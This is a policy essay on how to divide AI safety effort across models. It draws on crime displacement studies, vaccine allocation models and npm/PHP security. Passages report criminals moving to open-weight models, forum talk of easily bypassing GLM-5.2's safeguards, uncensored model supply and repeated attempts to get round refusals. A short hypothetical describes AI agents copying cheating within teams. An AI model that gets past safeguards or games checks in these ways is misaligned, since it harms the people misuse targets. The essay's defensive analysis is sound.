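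Safeguards on closed models mainly delay determined criminals, who can switch to open-weight models once those catch up. Suppose a new ability would let criminals cause ten units of harm a month, and no open-weight model has it yet. Perfect safeguards on every closed model would prevent 60 units of harm if open-weight models caught up after six months, and 30 if they caught up after three. Someone who never considers another model would be stopped for longer. If open-weight models already have an ability, safeguards on closed models don't delay determined criminals.

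Price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was much less capable on this test. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testing of the open-weight models.

### Evidence from criminals

Hackers are using models that nobody can withdraw. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

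The trade in resold access suggests that not all misuse moves to open models. If open models met every attacker's needs, few would pay for illicit access to closed ones. Operators of closed models can therefore still prevent some misuse by finding and shutting down the accounts that resellers use, although some of the resellers' customers will then turn to open models.

Criminals also discuss open models. A security consultant told Axios that when GLM-5.2 came out, users of Russian-language forums talked about how easily they could get round its safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). If they ran it on their own computers, they would also not need to buy criminal chatbots or stolen access. But the same consultant thought that much AI-generated malware was still poor and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. Attackers without that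 skill may gain little from switching to an open model.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of the supply of models without working safeguards. It identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face by following links from known examples to related models and datasets. A third had spread to five other large platforms, where Hugging Face's moderators can't remove them.

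The count includes models that nobody had altered to remove safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that never had safeguards and has been downloaded more than 19 million times. Most of those downloads may have been for legitimate work, so the total is a poor measure of the amount of crime.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the models in use and found 52 web applications and 229 open-source programs built on them. Most were for unrestricted chat or erotic role-play, though some helped with hacking. They also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. They describe an earlier investigation that examined 212 malicious AI services and identified only eight models behind them. Criminal use may therefore be concentrated too, but not necessarily on the most downloaded models.

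None of this evidence measures displacement, because it does not show which models the same people used before. A criminal who uses an open model may have started with it rather than switched from a closed one. Some of the recent growth may also come from people who would never have attempted an attack without AI. To attribute the growth to safeguards on closed models, researchers would need to see misuse fall on those models and rise on others at about the same time.

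### What research on policing suggests

Criminologists have studied a similar problem for decades. When police concentrate on a few high-crime streets, known as hot spots, offenders could move round the corner. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) examined this during police crackdowns on a drug market and a prostitution market in Jersey City. Crime fell in the surrounding blocks as well. Offenders told the researchers that moving would have taken them away from familiar places and regular customers.

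*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures, such as cameras and better lighting, that make crime harder in particular places. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement. Crime had moved in 26% of these, and in 27% the benefit had spread to places or targets outside the project. Where the data allowed a comparison, less crime had usually moved than had been prevented.

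*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment with less encouraging results. Working with the researchers, the city of Bogotá randomly assigned extra policing, better street services, both or neither to 1,919 streets for eight months. Property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, but murder and rape did not, and may have fallen across the city. People who steal for money can switch streets more easily than people who attack someone in a quarrel.

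Fraud and malware resemble property crime in this respect. A drug dealer who moves to another street loses customers, but a fraudster can send the same request to another model in seconds, so displacement between models could be greater than these studies found between places. It may still be small among people who act on impulse, such as a teenager who asks an image tool to undress a classmate and gives up when it refuses.

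Car theft is a closer comparison, because thieves choose between protected and unprotected products. West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues (1976) reported in *Crime as Opportunity* that thieves in London then took fewer new cars and more old ones. Safeguards only in the newest or most popular models could shift misuse in the same way, because older open-weight models remain available.

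### How to measure displacement between models

Criminologists have a formula that researchers could adapt. Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced it in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*:

Q = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

For AI, A would be the number of misuse attempts on the newly protected model, B the number on models people might switch to, and C the number on models the change should not affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. Dividing by C removes general growth in misuse, which would otherwise look like displacement.

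Suppose monthly attempts fall from 1,000 to 660 on the protected model, rise from 500 to 682 on its substitutes, and rise from 2,000 to 2,200 on the comparison models. Then Q = (0.31 − 0.25) / (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.3, so about 30% of the prevented misuse has moved to the substitutes. At −1, displacement cancels the whole benefit. A positive value means that misuse has fallen on the substitutes too, perhaps because some people gave up.

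Several developers and hosting companies would have to count misuse attempts in the same way and share weekly totals for each kind, which they could do without revealing anyone's conversations. A developer that already planned to introduce a safeguard could switch it on at different times in randomly chosen regions, which would help separate its effect from that of other events. For models run on private computers, researchers would need indirect signs, such as downloads of models without safeguards and discussion on criminal forums.

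A controlled experiment could fill part of this gap. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless task that one chatbot has instructions to refuse, pay them for completing it, and record how many try another model and how long they persist. They could also vary the quality and price of the alternatives to estimate how much each affects switching. Volunteers are not criminals, but their behaviour would provide some evidence about the casual users who make up part of the problem.

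The results would affect how to divide a budget. If deliberate misuse causes half of all harm, and 30% of that harm would move to a less protected model, people who switch account for about 15% of all harm. In the earlier example with four equally useful models, an even split would then still not do better than protecting only the two largest, but it would be worth giving every model one unit of effort before adding more to the largest.

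## What vaccination and software repair show about limited supply

Health services ration vaccine early in a pandemic, and the people who secure open-source software have far more code than they can check. Researchers in both fields have studied how to allocate limited protection in more detail than AI researchers have. They have not found a target that is always best, but they know a good deal about what the best target depends on.

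### Influenza and the people who spread it

In *Optimizing influenza vaccine distribution*, Medlock and Galvani (2009) worked out who in the United States should get scarce flu vaccine first. They simulated a population of 17 age groups, taking contact rates between groups from surveys in eight European countries and death rates from the 1918 and 1957 pandemics. A computer then searched for the best division of doses on each of five measures, including infections, deaths and economic cost.

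The best plans generally started with schoolchildren and adults aged 30 to 39. Children infect one another at school and take the virus home, and their parents pass it on to other adults. "If you can stop transmission, you can protect the people who are vulnerable," Medlock told Time magazine.

According to *Vaccination Strategies* (Segre, 2020), a university lecture on the model, 62 to 63 million well-placed doses were enough to end the simulated outbreak when the reproduction number was 1.4. Spreading doses evenly would have required vaccinating at least 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%, of the population of 300 million, which is about 86 million doses. Targeting therefore saved about a quarter of the vaccine. It saved nine tenths in the earlier network example, where hubs had ten times as many links as other points, a much larger difference than the one between age groups.

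The advice changed when there were fewer than about 37 million doses of vaccine. The plan that prevented the most deaths under 1957 death rates then put elderly people first. So few doses could not slow the virus much, and they prevented more deaths when they went directly to the people most likely to die.

The choice of plan could matter a great deal. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned to first vaccinate people aged six months to 24 years. In one scenario, this led to 59 million infections and 139,000 deaths, and Medlock and Galvani's plan prevented 15 million of those infections and 31,000 of those deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The CDC should rethink its H1N1 vaccination strategy, study says* (2009). The real pandemic killed far fewer Americans, so the comparison between the plans is more useful than the totals.

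Vaccine also arrived late in 2009. Medlock, Meyers and Galvani (2009), in *Optimizing allocation for a delayed influenza vaccination campaign*, repeated the exercise with 45 million doses in mid-October and 20 million in each of the next four weeks. This time they included people with medical conditions that made hospitalization three times as likely and death nine times as likely. The best plan for preventing deaths started with these people, while the best plan for preventing hospitalizations started with schoolchildren and young adults. The first plan led to 8,000 fewer deaths than the second, but 44,000 more hospitalizations.

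Delay weakened the case for vaccinating spreaders because many had already been ill. With a reproduction number of 1.7, 45% of schoolchildren had caught the virus before the first dose arrived, compared with 11% when the number was 1.4.

Anyone allocating AI safety effort also has to choose what to count. Counting harmful answers favours work on the most widely used models, whereas counting deaths may favour work on a less popular companion chatbot with many distressed users. Timing matters here too, since testing a base model does the most good before other developers build on it. But AI safety work lacks most of vaccination's indirect benefit, because making one chatbot safer rarely protects another's users.

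### COVID-19 and the people most at risk

*Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus* (Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues, 2021) compared five ways to start a vaccination campaign: with people under 20, adults aged 20 to 49, all adults over 20, adults over 60, or everyone at once. Its simulations covered a year of the pandemic, with 0.2% of the population vaccinated each day and at most 70% of any age group accepting the vaccine. In the main scenarios, the vaccine was 90% effective and blocked transmission.

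| Aim | Best group to start with when R₀ is 1.15 | Best group to start with when R₀ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest infections | Ages 20 to 49 | Ages 20 to 49 |
| Fewest deaths | Ages 20 to 49, by a small margin if vaccine is plentiful | Over 60 |

R₀ is the reproduction number before anyone is immune. The lower value represents a country whose restrictions almost stop cases from growing. The best group to vaccinate first to prevent deaths changed when R₀ was between 1.2 and 1.3. Children were never the best group to start with in these results because the simulation assumed they caught the virus less easily than adults. When Bubar and colleagues dropped that assumption, starting with people under 20 prevented more infections than starting with ages 20 to 49.

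When doses are limited, vaccinating the people who spread a virus most can conflict with vaccinating those most likely to die from it. Suppose an older person has a 30% chance of catching the virus and a 5% chance of dying if infected. A fully effective dose for that person prevents 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 deaths. A student's risk of death is close to zero, so a dose for the student prevents as many deaths only if it prevents 0.3 infections among older people on average. That is plausible when the virus is barely spreading, because stopping one infection may end a chain of transmission. When the virus is spreading fast, those older people will probably catch it from someone else.

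Vaccinating the student also does less good if the vaccine prevents illness but not transmission. In the simulations, vaccinating people over 60 first prevented the most deaths at both rates of spread when the vaccine blocked no more than half of transmission.

Planners may not know in advance which situation applies. *Vaccinating to Protect a Vulnerable Subpopulation* (Dushoff, Plotkin and colleagues, 2007) warns that they often know too little about how groups mix, and that immunity changes from year to year. Bubar and colleagues still considered starting with older adults a safe choice for preventing deaths. Even where another plan did better, the difference was small, because the risk of death rises steeply with age.

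Since most AI safety work has little indirect benefit, the COVID-19 results support prioritising the models that do the most direct harm, which are those with high exposure and severe failures. Health planners can estimate a person's risk from their age, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for how much harm a model's next failure will do.

Bubar and colleagues also modeled checking people for antibodies and skipping those who had them. In a simulation based on New York City, where about 27% of people had antibodies in August 2020, this prevented many more infections and deaths with the same vaccine supply. A safety team can do something similar with almost no effort by finding out what other teams have already tested before picking a model.

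### Protection that only partly works

As a flu vaccine becomes less effective, the plan that prevents the most deaths shifts towards vaccinating elderly people, according to HealthDay's *Flu vaccines have high impact even with relatively low efficacy*.

*Non-selective distribution of infectious disease prevention may outperform risk-based targeting* proves that planners should target the people at highest risk only if the protection is effective enough. Using data on men who have sex with men in 58 countries, it finds that giving out HIV-prevention drugs without regard to risk often works better than targeting.

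Repeated exposure is one way this can happen. Suppose each exposure carries a 10% chance of infection, and one person has 50 exposures while another has ten.

| Protection | Chance of infection after 50 exposures | Chance of infection after 10 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 65.1% |
| Halves the risk of each exposure | 92.3% | 40.1% |
| Cuts the risk of each exposure by 95% | 22.2% | 4.9% |

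The weak protection lowers the first person's risk by 7 percentage points and the second person's by 25. The strong protection lowers the first person's risk more, by 77 points compared with 60.

People also try repeatedly to get past safeguards on AI models. If a new safeguard halves the chance that a single trick works, someone who tries fifty will usually still succeed, while someone who tries a few may give up. A weak safeguard may therefore do more good on a model with many casual users than on one that attracts persistent attackers. The safeguard may hold up even less well than the table suggests, because an attacker learns from each refusal, whereas a person's exposures to a virus are largely accidental.

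### Two towns and 500 doses

Suppose two separate towns of 1,000 people each face an infection with a reproduction number of 2, and there are 500 doses of a perfect vaccine. Giving all the doses to one town leaves about 797 people infected across the two. An even split leaves about 874.

The result comes from a standard formula for the size of an epidemic. In a town of N people where V are immune, the number who eventually catch the infection, Z, satisfies

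Z = (N − V) × (1 − e^(−R₀Z/N)).

The part in brackets is the chance that a susceptible person is ever exposed to the infection. That chance depends on Z, so a computer solves the equation by guessing Z, putting the guess into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess until the answer stops changing.

With no vaccine, 797 people in each town catch the infection. The first 250 doses in a town lower that to 437, preventing 360 infections. The next 250 prevent the remaining 437, because they bring the town to its herd immunity threshold of 1 − 1/2, or 50%. Giving all 500 doses to one town therefore prevents 797 infections, while splitting them evenly between the two towns prevents 720.

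| Doses available | Infected if one town gets up to 500 doses before the other gets any | Infected with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,594 | 1,594 |
| 250 | 1,234 | 1,247 |
| 500 | 797 | 874 |
| 750 | 437 | 464 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, derived a general rule for vaccinating separate towns of different sizes. Under this rule, planners first bring the largest town or group of towns they can to the herd immunity threshold, then give any remaining doses to the smallest town left.

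The best plan can therefore reverse abruptly as supply grows. For example, if towns of 100,000 and 200,000 people face the same infection and there are 50,000 doses, the best plan gives them all to the smaller town. With 100,000 doses, it gives them all to the larger town, which leaves about 79,700 people infected. Keeping 50,000 doses for the smaller town and giving the rest to the larger one would leave about 87,400 infected.

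Keeling and Shattock expected most people to find such plans unacceptable, especially those in the unprotected town. But efficiency and fairness conflict less when people travel between towns. If 1% of infections in the two-town example cross from one town to the other, protecting one town leaves 872 people infected, almost the same as the 874 for an even split. If 5% cross, protecting one town leaves 929 infected, and the even split is clearly better. The even split leaves 874 infected in both cases because the towns are identical, so as many infections arrive in each as leave.

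Adding differences in risk also made the best plan more even. When a fifth of each town's people were especially vulnerable and vaccine was scarce, the best plan split it equally between the vulnerable people in both towns.

A rough plan can do nearly as well as the best one. *Effectiveness and equity of vaccination strategies against Rift Valley fever* simulated vaccinating livestock across a group of islands. With enough vaccine for 5% of the animals, the best allocation prevented 14.8% of infections and a proportional one prevented 12.0%. With enough for 30%, the figures were 63.8% and 58.0%. Dividing effort in proportion to harm also came close to the best result in the earlier example with four AI models.

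The two-town result could apply to AI agents. Suppose a company runs two separate teams, and cheating dies out in a team once half of its agents resist copying it. Getting one team to that threshold may prevent more cheating than getting both halfway there. If the teams share code, this advantage could disappear quickly, as it did when 1% of infections crossed between towns. Harms that do not spread have no herd immunity threshold, so for them the two-town result is not a reason to concentrate on one model.

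### Measles and the cost of leaving gaps

High average vaccination coverage can hide places where few people are vaccinated. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases, with a reproduction number often estimated at 12 to 18. At 15, the herd immunity threshold is about 93%.

Suppose each case of a disease would infect 15 people if no one were immune, and 95% of people are immune in a country of 100 equal-sized towns. If every town is at 95%, each case causes 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 new ones and outbreaks die out. If 90 of the towns are at 98% and the other ten are at 68%, the national average is still 95%, but each case in those ten towns causes 15 × 0.32 = 4.8 new ones. An outbreak there would reach about 99% of the people who are not immune.

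Real outbreaks follow this pattern. In 2025, measles spread through a community in West Texas where many parents had not vaccinated their children. Texas health officials counted 762 cases before the outbreak ended, and two unvaccinated children died.

The average safety score of AI models can mislead in the same way if failures are concentrated among speakers of one language or users of one family of derivatives. The remedy is to report results for each group as well as the average, and set aside some effort for the worst-served groups. But these gaps usually endanger outsiders less than gaps in vaccination do, because measles can spread from an unvaccinated town to a baby elsewhere who is too young for the vaccine.

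### Smallpox and following the outbreak

Planners can also wait to see where a disease appears and vaccinate there. When William Foege joined the smallpox campaign in the late 1960s, the plan was to vaccinate everyone in the affected countries. In Nigeria he ran short of vaccine and used it only in villages that had reported cases, according to PRI (2013). Smallpox disappeared there within weeks, although the team had vaccinated only a small fraction of the population. The method became known as surveillance and containment. In ring vaccination, its best-known form, health workers vaccinate the people around each patient and often those people's contacts.

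It worked partly because smallpox spread slowly. D.A. Henderson, who led the worldwide campaign, recalled in Healio (2013) that the disease was much less contagious than many had believed. Lane, another veteran of the campaign, notes that six to eight weeks often passed between the first and last cases in a single family compound, so health workers had time to hear about a case, travel to the village and vaccinate the neighbours.

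AI testers could build a similar ring around a newly discovered fault. They would start with the model in which it appeared, then check the base model, its other derivatives and their most popular copies. Next they would check models trained on similar data, since even models without a common base often share errors. To respond this way, a team has to hold back part of its budget from routine testing.

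Ring protection depends on detecting cases. Smallpox left a visible rash that villagers could report, but misuse of a model on a private computer leaves no such sign. Speed is also a problem, because a way around a model's safeguards can spread online in minutes. Ring protection is therefore most promising for closed models and models run by hosting companies, where the company running the model can both spot a problem and change the model.

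### Packages that other software depends on

Software repair resembles the supply chain of AI models more closely than vaccination does. Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They install packages of code written by other people, and those packages often depend on others, so a flaw in one package can affect many programs.

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) studied npm, the main source of packages for the programming language JavaScript. Their data covered 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 others, published by about 40 maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others, and 20 maintainers could together reach more than half of all packages.

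They then estimated how far the average number of unchecked packages or maintainers that a user has to trust would fall if the most influential ones were checked.

| What npm checks | Effect on the average number left to trust |
|---|---|
| About 140 maintainers | Halves the number of maintainers |
| About 600 maintainers | Lowers it from about 40 to fewer than 5 |
| 300 packages | Halves the number of packages |
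| 1,500 packages | Cuts it to a tenth |
| 4,000 packages | Cuts it to a twenty-fifth |

The 140 maintainers are about 0.07% of the total, so the case for starting with a few is very strong. Each of the first 140 checks removes about 0.14 maintainers from the average, but each of the next 460 removes only about 0.03.

These estimates assume that a check always works and never needs repeating. But packages keep changing, and one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would contain more than 100,000 changed lines of code. Checking maintainers is easier to sustain because it mostly means confirming who they are, training them and securing their accounts.

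Attackers also do not always choose the largest targets. In 2018, one attacker took over an eslint-scope maintainer's account and published a malicious version of the package. Another persuaded the maintainer of event-stream to hand over publishing rights. Zimmermann and colleagues found 1,165 packages that reached at least as many others as event-stream, and 347 that reached more than eslint-scope by a broader count. A check limited to the 300 packages with the greatest reach could easily have missed both.

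Even when a fix exists, it does not reach everyone. Up to 40% of packages relied on code with a publicly known flaw. Developers can lock their software to particular versions of the packages it uses, which keeps it stable but blocks fixes until they update the lock. About two thirds of published security warnings had no fix, although many of these were for packages that were malicious from the start, so there was nothing to fix.

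As in software, influence is concentrated in a few base models, and securing publishers' accounts is valuable. An attacker who took over the account of a leading redistributor on Hugging Face could expose a large share of the people who download models to tampered files. Strong login protection for the biggest publishers would cost far less than red-teaming their models.

The comparison with software is weaker for repair. A program that has not locked its package versions gets the corrected package at its next installation, but someone has to rebuild each fine-tuned or compressed model from the corrected base model. Checking before release is therefore even more important for a base model than for a package.

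### Deep work on a few projects, automated work on many

Alpha-Omega, a project of the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), does both. Google and Microsoft started it in February 2022 with a $5 million grant, according to Alpha-Omega. Alpha pays for security work on the most critical open-source projects and deals directly with their maintainers. Omega set out to run automated analysis on at least 10,000 widely used projects and advise their maintainers on repairs, according to OpenSSF.

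The deep work is expensive. In 2023 Alpha-Omega gave just over $2.8 million to eight organisations, an average of about $350,000 each. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits the grants with improving security at many of the most important open-source projects. By then, Amazon Web Services had joined Google and Microsoft as a funder.

AI companies now pay for some of this work. In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and four other organisations gave $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. Woeste (2026), of the security non-profit OSTIF, reported record productivity in the first half of the year, including published work with Alpha-Omega. Grants and audits measure effort rather than attacks prevented, so they are weak evidence that this division of money is best.

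The arithmetic still explains why the project has two halves. At $350,000 each, $12.5 million would support about 36 organisations. Spread over 10,000 projects, it would provide $1,250 each, enough for automated checks but not for weeks of an expert's time.

Automated checks can also create work that nobody has time to do. Some developers surveyed in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) complained of so many warnings from security tools that they struggled to pick out the real threats. They also worried about widely used packages that nobody maintained anymore. A warning about such a package achieves little unless someone pays for the repair.

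A fund for AI models could copy this structure. At $36,000 each, $12.5 million would buy about 350 of the repeated agent tests described earlier, enough for the leading base models but only a tiny share of their derivatives. Quick automated tests could cover the rest. The fund would also need money for repairs, which Alpha-Omega's grants provide for software. But models can't be repaired in the same way. An engineer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines and then test the result, whereas retraining a model to refuse one request may change how it answers many others.

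### The PHP emergency

Fixing a central component can protect many people at once. PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70% of websites, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). On 21 October 2026, a handful of PHP developers released four updated versions to repair two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with AI models. The flaws let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in.

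However, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026), and several security companies also saw attempts before the fixes came out (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026). Somebody had published a working attack online that week, and security agencies told operators to install the fix at once or take their systems offline (Kelly, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026).

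Many operators could not act immediately. InfoQ reported that they spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the right update and how to tell whether it had worked.

The same fix protects more websites when their owners install it faster. Suppose that each day attackers break into a tenth of the remaining unrepaired websites, and then owners install the fix on half of the other unrepaired sites. Attackers eventually get into about 18% of all sites. If owners install the fix on only a tenth each day, attackers get into about 53%, and if on only a hundredth, about 92%.

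The outcome in October was better than many people had feared. By the 26th, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). That same day, Fadilpašić's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) reported a further serious flaw that would not get an emergency fix. The developers of a central component have to keep protecting it, and they have to ration their effort too.

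Users of closed models face no such race, but with open-weight models the race can be harder to win than it was with PHP. Website owners want the repair because an attack would hurt them, but someone who uses a model for fraud has a reason to keep the faulty version. Users who want the fix may not know which base model their copy came from, just as many operators did not know whether they ran PHP. Hugging Face and other platforms could help them by keeping better records of where models come from, alerting people who downloaded a faulty version and making the corrected one the default download.
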